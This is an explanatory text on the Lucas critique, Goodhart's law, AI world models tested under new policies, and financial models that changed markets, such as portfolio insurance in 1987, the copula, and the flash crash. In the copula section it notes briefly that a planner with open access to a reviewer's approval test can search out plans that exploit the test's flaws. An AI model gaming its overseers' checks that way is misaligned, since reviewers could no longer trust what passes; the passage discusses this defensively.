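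Lucas's first premise is that $\theta$ summarises people's decision rules, or how households and firms respond to their circumstances. His second is that the best decision rule depends on what people expect, including what they expect of policy. For example, a household will spend more of an extra 1,000 dollars if it expects to receive the same sum every year. A new policy therefore changes $\theta$ as well as $x$. If $\lambda$ describes the government's rule for setting $x$, the model should contain $\theta(\lambda)$ instead of a fixed $\theta$.

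Suppose households normally can't tell at first whether a rise in income will last, so they give the latest year's income a weight of 30 per cent when they forecast their future income. If the government then announces a permanent increase in everyone's income, households that believe the announcement raise their spending by the full amount at once. With households discounting the future by 5 per cent a year, Lucas's formula for the spending equation that held before the announcement predicts only about a third of that rise in the first year and 84 per cent of it by the fifth.

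To work out how $\theta$ changes, an economist needs a theory of expectations. Lucas used rational expectations, which John Muth had developed in 1961. People have rational expectations if the probabilities they act on are the true ones, given their information. They still make mistakes, but not systematic ones that they could have corrected. A model with rational expectations is a case of the fixed point from the last section, since the forecasts people act on turn out to be right on average. Lucas did not think people instantly grasp every new policy, and he argued that outsiders can predict people's responses only when both groups have the same view of what the policy is.

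### Why a good forecasting record is not enough

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well a few quarters ahead, but he thought this success came from forecasters' habits that the models' own theory could not justify. Forecasters mostly ignored data from before 1947, although more data should have improved their estimates of a fixed $\theta$. They also re-estimated their equations often, and if an equation's recent predictions had been too high, they lowered its new predictions by the average recent error.

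These habits make sense if $\theta$ drifts over time. A small drift hardly affects a forecast for the next quarter, and the forecaster can correct for it when new data arrive. A simulation of the next twenty years gets no new data, so its uncertainty keeps growing. A model can therefore produce accurate short-term forecasts and worthless long-term simulations. Accurate forecasts are also little evidence of how well the model would predict the effects of a new policy, because the forecaster usually made them while the old policy was in force. AI weather models have a similar weakness, as they can forecast storms well and still respond wrongly to a tiny disturbance.

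Lucas argued that some policies change behaviour immediately, so the old equations can fail even in the first year. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households know that their incomes will soon recover, so they keep spending and save less. The old equation would predict too large a cut in spending from the first month.

### An investment tax credit

Lucas calculated the effects of a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. In 1967, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by assuming that firms expect any tax change to be permanent. But governments often use a credit to fight a recession, and then they want firms to see it as temporary and buy machinery sooner.

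As an example, a machine might cost 100 dollars, with a cost of capital of 14 per cent a year and depreciation of 15 per cent a year. Without a credit, a firm that buys the machine and sells it a year later pays 114 dollars, including the cost of capital, and gets back 85, so a year's use costs 29 dollars. A permanent 10 per cent credit lowers the price of new machines to 90 dollars. The firm then pays 102.60 but sells the used machine for only 76.50, because buyers could get a new one at a discount. A year's use costs 26.10, a saving of 2.90.

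If firms know that the credit will end after a year, the used machine will fetch the full 85 dollars, and a year's use costs only 17.60 dollars. While the credit is off, firms that expect it to return also behave differently, because they expect used machines to lose value, which makes buying now more expensive.

| What firms expect | Cost of a year's use, credit off | Credit on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
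| No credit, then a permanent one | 29.00 | 26.10 | 2.90 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 30.70 | 17.60 | 13.10 |
| On and off in alternate years | 37.50 | 17.60 | 19.90 |

In Lucas's model, the amount of machinery firms want rises in proportion to the fall in this cost. In the second case, switching on the credit therefore has about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit, and in the third case about 7 times. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year and thought a more realistic delay would reduce the ratio somewhat.

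Much of the extra investment in credit years is investment that firms put off in years without the credit. Averaged over both kinds of year, the alternating credit lowers the cost of a year's use by 1.45 dollars, exactly half as much as a permanent credit does. A reviewer who looked only at the credit years would greatly overestimate how much machinery the policy adds in the long run.

### Inflation and Goodhart's law

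The Phillips curve is the tendency of unemployment to be lower, and output higher, when inflation is high. In the 1960s and 1970s, many economists inferred from it that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas described an economy in which the data show such a curve but the policy would fail.

Suppose that a baker sees the price of bread rise by 3 per cent more than expected. If only bread has become dearer, it pays to bake more, but if all prices have risen equally, it doesn't. The baker can't tell which has happened and so responds partly. Adding up all producers gives

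$$y_t-y_t^*=b\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(p_t-\bar p_t),$$

where $y_t-y_t^*$ is the gap between output and its trend, $p_t$ is the general price level and $\bar p_t$ is what people expected it to be, all in logarithms. The number $b$ measures how strongly producers respond to a rise in their own relative price. The variance of relative prices is $\tau^2$, and that of the general price level around its expected value is $\sigma^2$.

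As long as inflation averages 2 per cent, a year of 4 per cent inflation surprises people and raises output, so the data show a stable trade-off. If the government then aims for 4 per cent every year, people come to expect it and are no longer surprised, and output returns to its trend. A more erratic policy also weakens the response to surprises. If $\sigma$ rises from $\tau$ to $3\tau$, the fraction in the formula falls from a half to a tenth, so the same surprise raises output only a fifth as much.

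In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart made a similar observation about the Bank of England's attempts to control the money supply. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it to control an outcome. If a central bank restricts one kind of bank deposit because its growth has usually preceded inflation, banks and their customers may switch to another kind, and the restricted deposits stop predicting inflation. The law is broader than Lucas's argument and includes cases where people deliberately manipulate a measure. But Lucas explained in detail how one kind of collapse happens, so his argument can sometimes help a forecaster calculate what will replace the old regularity.

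### How much the critique matters in practice

If Lucas was right, equations estimated before a large change in policy should fail after it. Many economists have looked for such failures in the United States, where the Federal Reserve began to respond much more strongly to inflation around 1980. By one estimate, it raised interest rates by 0.81 percentage points for each point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1.53 points from 1987 to 1997. Yet simple equations that ignore expectations often seemed to fit both periods.

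Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to explain this with simulations. He built model economies in which people look ahead and know the central bank's rule. Halfway through each run, he changed the rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve had changed its own. He then fitted equations without expectations to the simulated data and tested whether their coefficients had changed. The test should give a false alarm in 5 per cent of runs even if the coefficients were stable. Across 18 combinations of economy, equation and policy change, it detected a break in a median of 6 per cent of runs and a maximum of 16 per cent. The coefficients moved little, so Rudebusch concluded that the critique was valid but had a modest effect in this case. The effect was larger in economies that respond more strongly to interest rates.

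*Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) simulated an economy in which changes of policy mattered a lot, but a standard statistical test failed to detect them in samples as small as the real ones. A failure to find breaks would then be weak evidence that none had occurred. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's model reproduced real economic fluctuations poorly and that its central bank controlled the money supply instead of interest rates.

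Rudebusch's simulations left out two things that probably matter. He held the inflation target constant, which excludes the policy in Lucas's Phillips curve example. He also strengthened the central bank's early response to inflation, because the historical response was too weak to keep his simulated economies stable. Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, kept that weak response. In their simulations, the change in policy rule altered both the coefficients and the size of the unexplained errors. Tests like Rudebusch's assume the errors stay the same size, so they can give misleading results when the size changes.

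Models designed to withstand the Lucas critique have not always been more stable in practice. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested several in *Are Deep Parameters Stable?* (2003). They found that some models with explicit expectations may be less stable when policy changes than better-fitting models without them, according to Vansteenberghe's *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026). *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) reviewed earlier studies and found no remaining support for the critique after discounting models of doubtful quality.

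Some groups may react to a policy change much sooner than others. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker began a severe campaign against inflation. Blanchard (1984), in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but a substantial one on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. This may be because bond traders profit from anticipating the central bank, while contracts fix many wages and prices. A reviewer in 1979 could have relied on the old wage equations for a few years, but not on the old bond equations.

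A successful policy can also hide a relation that still exists. In a house with a good thermostat, the indoor temperature hardly changes however much gas the boiler burns, so a record of both would suggest that the boiler has no effect. McLeay and Tenreyro make the same point about central banks in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*. A bank that wants to stabilise both output and inflation will push inflation up when output is low, which tends to make the two negatively correlated even though the underlying Phillips curve is positive. McLeay and Tenreyro use methods that allow for this and find a robust Phillips curve in American data. Someone who relied on the raw correlation might conclude that output no longer affects inflation and wrongly approve a plan to let the economy overheat.

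Most of this evidence concerns moderate changes in how one central bank responds to ordinary fluctuations, so it doesn't show that the critique is unimportant in general. A new tax credit or a permanently higher inflation target may change people's expectations far more.

### Relations that stay the same when the policy changes

One response is to base forecasts on policy-invariant relations, which stay the same when the policy changes. Economists usually look for them in people's preferences and in technology. In the tax example, depreciation and the demand for the firms' products are assumed to stay the same whatever the government does, and the economist uses them to calculate what firms will do under each policy. Many central banks have models of this kind, called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models.

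Data gathered under a single policy are not enough to confirm that a relation would hold under a different one. Vansteenberghe cites Thomas Sargent's 1976 demonstration that two equations can fit such data equally well and differ only in which one still holds after the policy changes. A relation's having held through earlier changes is useful evidence, but it might still fail under a new kind of change.

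### Modest interventions

Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, asked when equations fitted to past behaviour are still good enough to forecast a policy's effects. In their model, the money supply grows by about 3 or about 13 per cent a year, depending on which of two policies is in force. People can't observe the policy, so they infer it from recent money growth.

Suppose the slow-growth policy is in force and the central bank adds a little extra money every month for four years. People's confidence that the old policy still holds falls from 98 per cent to 4 per cent. By the end, their changed expectations have lowered output by nearly 4 per cent, roughly cancelling the stimulus that the old equations predict. If the bank adds the same total in four huge monthly steps, people quickly become almost certain that the policy has changed, but they change their minds when the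 additions stop. After four years, the effect of expectations on output is only about a twentieth as large. A small but persistent departure from past policy can therefore cause a larger forecast error than a large but brief one.

Leeper and Zha propose dividing an intervention's predicted effect by the usual variation in the effects of policy surprises. They call an intervention modest if the result stays well below 2, and treat a higher figure only as a warning. When they made the two policies more alike, with money growth of 6.4 and 9.4 per cent, the persistent intervention raised prices by 19 per cent but barely changed people's beliefs. They conclude that many of the interventions the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest.

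Some economists predict a policy's effects as if each step took people by surprise. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, used this method to choose a path for American interest rates over the eight quarters from the start of 2006. The best path required large surprises in the same direction for several quarters in a row. They acknowledge that this makes it less credible that people would keep being surprised.

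### Combining surprises and news

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that under certain conditions an economist can predict the effects of a new central bank rule from data gathered under the old one, without a complete model of the economy. The data must show how people responded when the bank departed from its rule or signalled that it would do so later.

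Suppose that a central bank raises interest rates by 2 points for each point of inflation above its target. A rise in oil prices leaves inflation 2.5 points too high, so the bank raises rates by 5 points. A reviewer wants to know what would have happened if the rule had been 3 points for each point. Past surprises show that when the bank adds 1 point to what its rule requires, inflation falls by 0.25 points. The rule then calls for a rate 0.5 points lower, so the net increase is 0.5 points. A surprise of size $\nu$ would produce the interest rate that the new rule requires if

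$$5+0.5\,\nu=3\,(2.5-0.25\,\nu).$$

The solution is $\nu=2$. Under the new rule, inflation would be 2 points above target and rates 6 points above normal. The reviewer did not need to know why households and firms respond as they do.

This calculation is enough if every effect lasts one period. If effects last longer, people also care about future interest rates. A series of surprises would then not reproduce the new rule, because nobody would expect the next one. The economist has to combine today's surprise with news about rates in each later period, so that people expect the same path of rates as under the new rule. This gives one equation and one unknown for each period.

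The result requires that policy affect people's behaviour only through the path of interest rates they expect, whatever the reason for that path. Many standard models meet this condition. Lucas's Phillips curve example doesn't, because how strongly its producers respond depends on how erratic policy has made prices. McKay and Wolf also assume that people understand the new rule and that effects are proportional to the size of the change. Their method therefore suits a change in how strongly a central bank reacts to inflation better than a change in its inflation target.

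In principle, the method needs evidence on the effects of news about policy in every future period, but economists have good evidence on only a few kinds of policy surprise. McKay and Wolf used two, one that affected interest rates briefly and one that affected them more gradually, and looked for the combination that came closest to each new rule. For a shock to investment, they could closely imitate several rules, but not one that held interest rates fixed.

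### AI models under new rules

A world model is an AI system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change, so that a planner can try out actions in simulation. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) tested whether such models can predict an economy after a change of policy. For the test, called DSGE-Gym, Xu trained five kinds of model, from a simple linear one to modern neural networks, on data from eight simulated economies. The models then had to predict the next period after the government or central bank adopted a new rule.

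The learned models were very accurate on familiar states. In the simplest economy, their typical error was between 0.004 and 0.08 times a variable's normal variation. When the government there spent more and its spending took longer to return to normal after a shock, the error rose to between 0.7 and 2.9 times that variation. It was also large after more generous unemployment benefits, a carbon tax and cheaper entry for new firms. Cheaper entry raised the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4, beyond anything in the training data, and the errors reached 13 to 19 times the normal variation.

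In the other four economies, errors under new rules stayed below 0.3. Most of these rules made the economy fluctuate less, so it stayed in states that the training data covered. A reviewer can use this result without understanding the learned model. If the plan would move the economy outside the range of the training data, the model's past accuracy is very weak evidence that its prediction is right.

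Training on simulated data that included the new rules cut most of the large errors at least tenfold, but this no longer tested the models on unfamiliar policies. The ground truth in DSGE-Gym was also an economic model, so the errors measure how far the learned models departed from its predictions. Real people's behaviour might also differ from those predictions. An AI planner trained on simulated data can therefore learn what economists believe about a new policy, including their mistakes.

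### Which relations does the plan assume will survive?

For the electric car credit from the first section, a reviewer could ask the finance ministry to list every relationship behind its forecast and explain why each should still hold under the plan. The cost to the budget will still equal the number of eligible cars times the credit, by definition. The time it takes to build a charging station probably won't change much either. But the number of extra cars people buy when the price falls by 1,000 dollars depends on how long they expect the lower price to last, so last year's discounts may be a poor guide. The reviewer should ask whether that relationship held through a similar change in the past.

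The reviewer should also ask what the ministry will tell buyers. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must tell them what policy to expect. A published rule, such as a credit that starts whenever unemployment passes 7 per cent, is a closed-loop plan whose effects people can learn and economists can estimate. A series of unexplained decisions is much harder to evaluate, because nobody knows how people will interpret them.

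If the ministry won't say when the credit will end, the reviewer can run the forecast under several assumptions about how long firms expect it to last. For a credit that firms have never had before, the saving on Lucas's 100-dollar machine is 2.90 dollars if they expect the credit to be permanent and 11.40 dollars if they expect it to end after a year. The forecast effect on investment therefore differs by a factor of about four.

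## Financial models that changed the markets they described

The firms in Lucas's tax example changed their behaviour because they learned of a policy. A financial model can also change behaviour if traders use it to decide what to buy and sell. The best-documented case is a formula for pricing options that three American economists published in 1973. Traders began using it the same year.

### What the Black-Scholes-Merton model says

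A call option is the right to buy a share at a set price, called the strike price, on or before a given date. A put option is the right to sell one on the same terms. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton worked out what an option should cost by showing how to copy it with a mixture of shares and either cash or borrowed money.

Suppose a share costs 100 dollars today and will be worth either 110 or 90 tomorrow. A call option with a strike price of 100 will then be worth either 10 dollars or nothing. A trader who borrows 45 dollars and buys half a share will own stock worth either 55 or 45 dollars tomorrow, which leaves 10 dollars or nothing after repaying the loan. This copy of the option costs the trader 5 dollars, so the option should cost 5 dollars too. At any other price, someone could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference without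 risk. The trader doesn't need to know how likely the share is to rise.

The full model assumes that prices move continuously and randomly, so the trader has to keep adjusting the copy. For a call that the holder can use only on its final day, the price is

$$C=S\,N(d_1)-Ke^{-rT}N(d_2),\qquad d_1=\frac{\ln(S/K)+(r+\sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt T},\qquad d_2=d_1-\sigma\sqrt T.$$

Here $S$ is the share price, $K$ the strike price, $T$ the time left, $r$ the interest rate and $\sigma$ the volatility, which measures how much the share price fluctuates. $N(x)$ is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below $x$. The number of shares in the copy is $N(d_1)$, which was one half in the example.

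Of the formula's inputs, only volatility is hard to observe. Traders therefore often use the formula in reverse, starting with an option's market price and calculating the volatility that would produce it, called the implied volatility. Since volatility is a property of the share, the model predicts the same implied volatility for options on the same share with different strike prices.

### Chicago before and after 1987

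The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein, a trader who had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply him with theoretical option prices, found that actual prices were 30 to 40 per cent higher. MacKenzie and Bamford recount in *Counterperformativity* that he called Scholes in a panic and told him the model was a joke. Scholes checked the model and replied that it was right, so Gladstein asked his firm for more money to sell overpriced options.

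Prices soon moved towards the model. MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue in *Constructing a market, performing theory* that the model succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it to look for mispriced options, not because it had discovered an existing pattern. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for finding two options on the same share with different implied volatilities. Subscribers could buy the cheaper option and sell the more expensive one, which tended to remove the difference. The economist Mark Rubinstein looked for the same differences when he tested the model, and he found that it fitted prices from 1976 to 1978 well.

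The fit broke down after the stock market crash of October 1987. Implied volatility began to vary with the strike price, and it still does.

The evidence doesn't settle how much the model changed prices before the crash. The new exchange also made professional traders compete, which could have lowered prices without any formula. Or the model may have been correct and traders took a few years to learn it, though the lasting change after 1987 is evidence against this. Crashes had been possible all along, so the close fit of the 1970s may have shown how traders priced options rather than how shares behave.

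MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, gives names to the ways in which economics can affect what it studies:

- Generic performativity means that people in the market use a theory or model. Healy (2006) objects that performativity is not very interesting if it holds for every social practice.
- Effective performativity means that using it makes a difference to what happens.
- Barnesian performativity, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, means that using it makes the market more like the model.
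- Counterperformativity means that using it makes the market less like the model.

Some models would not become accurate even if traders used them. MacKenzie argues that if Black and Scholes had made a mistake that doubled the option prices their formula gave, buyers who trusted it would have kept losing money and other traders would have exploited them.

### A rule that sells as prices fall

A pension fund can protect itself against a crash by buying put options, but these are expensive. In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that a fund could copy a put by trading, as the Black-Scholes-Merton model describes. This strategy became known as portfolio insurance.

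Suppose a fund wants to insure 100 shares, each worth 100 dollars, so that it can get at least 90 dollars for each in a year's time. Under the model, with a volatility of 20 per cent a year and no interest, the fund should hold 73 shares and keep the rest in cash. If the price quickly falls to 90 dollars, it should hold only 54 shares, and at 80 dollars only 31. If the price recovers, the fund buys shares back. In practice, most portfolio insurers used share index futures instead, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade.

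The model assumes that the fund can always trade at the current price without changing it. That is nearly true for one fund, but not for many funds that follow the same rule. Suppose that each fall of 1 per cent makes them sell enough to push the price down by a further $k$ per cent. An initial fall of $s$ per cent then becomes

$$s\,(1+k+k^2+\dots)=\frac{s}{1-k}.$$

If $k$ is 0.1, a fall of 5 per cent becomes 5.6 per cent. If eight times as much money follows the rule and $k$ rises to 0.8, the same fall becomes 25 per cent. At $k=1$, the fall has no limit in this simple model. In a real market, bargain hunters eventually buy, but the rule does not guarantee that they will buy soon enough.

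### The crash of October 1987

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash under Nicholas Brady, found that an investor following a typical portfolio insurance model had to sell more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after the market fell 10 per cent. The market fell about 10 per cent between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October, after bad trade figures and a proposal to tax corporate takeovers more heavily. The insurers fell behind with their selling, and over the weekend one client learned that it should sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday.

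| The task force's figures | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Shares covered by portfolio insurance | 60 to 90 |
| Sales that the models required by Friday's close | at least 12 |
| Sales actually made by then | less than 4 |
| Shares sold on Monday by three insurers | just under 2 |
| Futures sold on Monday by all insurers | 4 |
| Sales that the models required over the whole crash | 20 to 30 |
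| All shares traded in New York on Monday, a record volume | just under 21 |

On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6 per cent, its largest one-day fall. In New York, the largest insurance client sold shares in thirteen batches, worth almost 1.1 billion dollars in total. Financial History (2018) identifies the seller as the bank Wells Fargo, acting for General Motors. Other traders understood the rule and could see that the insurers had more to sell, so they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

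Fortune (1987) estimated that insured shares made up only about 2 per cent of the value of the stock market. But prices depend on how much people try to trade at once, and the models required sales about as large as New York's entire share trading on the busiest day it had ever had. The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity": the market could absorb a few investors' sales, but not everyone's at the same time.

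Rubinstein (1988) wrote in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* that most programmes still kept their clients above the promised minimum, but many did worse than expected because trading became expensive and prices jumped instead of moving continuously. Rubinstein had co-founded the main firm selling portfolio insurance.

### How much the rule contributed

According to Burr, the investment manager Bruce Jacobs argued that portfolio insurance fed the boom and then caused the crash. The task force gave portfolio insurance a prominent role in the crash, though not the only one, and agreed that it had encouraged pension funds to buy more shares while prices were rising. The staff of the American futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), rejected this view. They thought a cascade of selling by portfolio insurers could explain at most a brief and limited adjustment between share and futures prices.

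Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, pointed out that investors had sold on falling prices long before anyone had a formula for it. In his survey just after the 1987 crash, 10.2 per cent of institutional investors had a policy of selling to limit losses, but only 5.5 per cent used portfolio insurance. Some of the portfolio insurers' clients might have sold without it. About half of the institutions had thought or talked about the 1929 crash in the days before. London's market was down 10 per cent by midday on Monday, before New York opened.

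The timing of events on Tuesday suggests that the insurers' selling did affect share prices. The futures exchange suspended trading at 12.15, which stopped most of them from selling, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed, the insurers began selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the suspension also removed cheap futures that had been drawing buyers away from shares, so the rebound does not measure the insurers' effect alone. They probably made the crash worse, but nobody can say by how much because, as with Hurricane Esther, there is no comparison case without the intervention.

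### Shared risk limits

Other rules can also force many investors to sell at once. Foresight's *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*, a review for the British government, lists banks' capital requirements and loans secured on shares alongside portfolio insurance.

Suppose ten funds each hold 100 million dollars of shares, and each limits its risk by keeping the value of its shares multiplied by their daily volatility to at most 1 million dollars. The funds estimate volatility from the last 20 days. If prices moved by 1 per cent on each of those days, the funds are at their limit. If prices then fall 8 per cent the next day, the volatility estimate doubles to about 2 per cent. Each fund's shares are now worth 92 million dollars, but it can hold only about 49 million under its limit, so it has to sell about 43 million. The limit looks prudent for any one fund, but it makes the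 ten funds try to sell about 430 million dollars of shares in total just after a crash.

The Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees options traded on American exchanges, requires traders to deposit money against possible losses. It noticed that if it used a model based on the bell curve, an extreme price movement could suddenly make the required deposits much larger, and traders might then have to sell, adding to the turmoil. It switched to a model that treats extreme movements as fairly common, so a single one barely changes the deposits. The corporation assumed that catastrophes were likely in order to make them less likely, which MacKenzie and Bamford call deliberate counterperformativity.

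### The Gaussian copula and mortgage securities

Before 2008, banks pooled mortgages and other debts and sold claims on the pool in slices. The safest slices lost money only after the others had lost everything, so their safety depended on how many borrowers might default together. Banks and credit-rating agencies often estimated this with a model called the Gaussian copula. In its simplest form, borrower $i$ defaults if

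$$X_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,M+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i$$

falls below a threshold, where $M$ stands for the state of the economy, $Z_i$ for the borrower's own luck and $\rho$ for how strongly the borrowers' fortunes are linked. If two borrowers each have a 5 per cent chance of default, the chance that both default is 0.25 per cent when $\rho$ is 0, and about 1.2 per cent when $\rho$ is 0.5.

The model had known flaws, but MacKenzie and Bamford put more weight on how people used it. The rating agencies let the makers of these securities download their rating models, including separate ones for mortgages. The makers then searched, sometimes with automated systems, for the pool of debts with the highest yield that would still get the rating they wanted. Since risky debts pay more, this search tended to find the riskiest pool that would pass. Default rates on securities backed by risky mortgages were about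 a hundred times what the agency Standard & Poor's had assumed in 2006.

That assumption had been reasonable given past experience, before people built securities to exploit it. But house prices also collapsed, so we can't tell from the hundredfold error how much damage this exploitation did. A planner with unlimited access to a reviewer's approval test can similarly search for plans that exploit the test's mistakes. Keeping some tests private makes this harder.

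### Soros's theory of reflexivity

The investor George Soros proposed a more general theory in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). He argued that investors' views are always partly mistaken, and that trading on those views can change the companies whose value the prices are supposed to reflect.

One of his examples is the conglomerate boom of the 1960s. Suppose a company earns 10 million dollars a year and has 10 million shares, which investors value at 20 dollars each, or 20 times earnings. It issues 5 million new shares to buy a company that also earns 10 million dollars but costs only 10 times its earnings. Earnings per share rise from 1 dollar to 1.33, although neither business has improved. If investors mistake this for growth and still pay 20 times earnings, the share price rises to nearly 27 dollars, which makes the next purchase easier. The process can continue until investors stop believing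 in the growth.

Economists have objected that their own models already include feedback between beliefs and outcomes, as in Grunberg and Modigliani's proof that a public forecast can allow for its own effect. They also complain that Soros's theory doesn't predict how far a boom will go or when it will end, so almost any history of prices fits it. Soros replied that markets really are this uncertain, and that social scientists should not expect to predict as physicists do. His theory can still prompt a reviewer to check whether a high price is improving the figures that seem to justify it.

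### Profits that shrink after publication

Trading on an idea can also remove the opportunity to profit from it. Economists have published many characteristics that seem to predict which shares will do well, such as a low price relative to the company's assets. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff examined 97 of these characteristics, comparing returns during the period each original study covered with later returns, both before and after the study was published.

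Compared with the original studies, returns were 26 per cent lower between the end of the studies' data and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. Chance patterns in the original data could explain at most the first 26 percentage points. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 points to investors who learned of the strategies and traded on them. Returns held up better among shares that are risky or difficult to trade, which supports this explanation. The estimates depend on the sample, as an earlier draft, McLean and Pontiff (2013), covered 82 characteristics and put the declines at about 10 and 35 per cent.

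Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller repeated the test in 2020 with 241 stock characteristics in 39 countries, and found that returns reliably declined after publication only in the United States. Publication may therefore reduce them only where enough investors can trade on the findings cheaply.

AI models may speed up this process. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found that GPT-4 could predict share returns from news headlines, but that the profits fell as more investors adopted language models. Other things changed over the same years, so this doesn't prove that adoption caused the fall. If many funds rely on the same few models, they may also all buy or sell at once, as the portfolio insurers did.

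### What a back-test can show

A back-test applies a trading rule to past prices and calculates what it would have earned. It can expose programming errors and rules that would have lost money even without affecting the market. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) recommends testing a model only on periods later than the data it learned from, and judging it by its effects once in use. The paper is about government, but its advice also applies to investing. Testing on later periods helps to catch chance patterns, but it requires extra care with a language model, whose training text may describe what happened in the test period.

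A back-test cannot show how prices would respond if many people adopted the rule, because it uses prices from a market in which they had not. But it does show how much the rule would trade in a given situation, and a reviewer can multiply that by the amount of money likely to be managed under the rule. In the summer of 1987, portfolio insurance covered 60 billion dollars of shares. Selling 20 per cent of them after a 10 per cent fall in prices would have come to 12 billion dollars, more than half the value traded on what turned out to be New York's record day. To make this estimate, the reviewer would have had to find out how many funds followed similar rules, but not predict when prices would fall.

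A trial with real money measures the effect on prices, but only at the scale of the trial. In the simple model of portfolio insurance, eight times as much money made the extra fall 36 times as large. A reviewer could therefore cap the total amount that follows a rule and raise the cap in stages. Good results at one stage may still be a poor guide to the next, particularly if the market has been calm. The task force found that the assets under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987, so even a live trial that January would have tested the rule with less than a quarter of the money that followed it later that year.

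## Automated decision systems that react to one another

The portfolio insurers of 1987 all followed much the same rule, so a reviewer could have estimated the danger by adding up their sales. Programs with different rules can also trigger each other, even if their owners have never heard of one another. To foresee that, a reviewer has to know how each program responds to the others.

### A book for 23 million dollars

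In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) traced the price to the pricing programs of two sellers, profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

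Either rule is harmless against a seller who always charges 50 dollars. Profnath would charge 49.92 dollars, bordeebook would charge 63.53, and neither price would change again. But when the programs react to each other, each day multiplies the price by both factors. If profnath starts at $P_0$ and the factors are $a$ and $b$, its price after $n$ days is

$$P_n=P_0\,(ab)^n.$$

The price grows without limit if $ab$ is more than 1 and shrinks towards zero if it is less. Here $ab$ was about 1.268, so the price rose by about 27 per cent a day. At that rate, the price of a 100-dollar book passes 23 million dollars in about seven weeks. Profnath would have had to undercut its rival by more than 21 per cent to make prices fall. Someone who inspected only one program would have known only one factor and could not have calculated $ab$.

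The price peaked on 18 April, when someone at profnath noticed it and cut profnath's price to 106.23 dollars. Bordeebook's program then lowered its price to 134.97 dollars. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* points out that neither program had a sanity check on its prices. A limit in either program would have stopped the rise. If profnath's price had been capped at 200 dollars, bordeebook's would have stopped at 254 dollars.

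### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in less than five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on an index of 500 large American companies. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report that September, which the trade publication FOW summarises in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

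| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars |
| 14:41 to 14:44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within moments, sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up, and the price falls 3 per cent |
| 14:45:13 to 14:45:27 | These traders buy and resell over 27,000 contracts but keep only about 200, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
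| 14:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard stops trading for five seconds, after which the price begins to recover |
| 14:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| 15:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The fund's program aimed to sell contracts at 9 per cent of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. This rule slows selling when few people are trading, which makes it look cautious, but it also speeds up selling when volume rises without new buyers. That happened here because the high-frequency traders were passing contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

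The arithmetic resembles that of the book. Suppose each extra contract the program sells leads to $m$ trades in the same minute, as other programs pass it on. The program then sells $0.09m$ extra contracts in the next minute, so its extra sales grow from minute to minute if $m$ is more than about 11. In the worst 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they kept. The same fund manager had earlier spread a sale at least as large over five hours. Selling 75,000 contracts over five hours would mean 250 a minute. On 6 May the program averaged about 2,700 a minute until the pause.

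The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading programs were set to shut down automatically in unusual conditions. A shutdown protects the firm that uses it, but when many firms withdrew at once, some shares had almost no buyers. Accenture's share price fell from about 40 dollars to one cent and recovered within minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 14:40.

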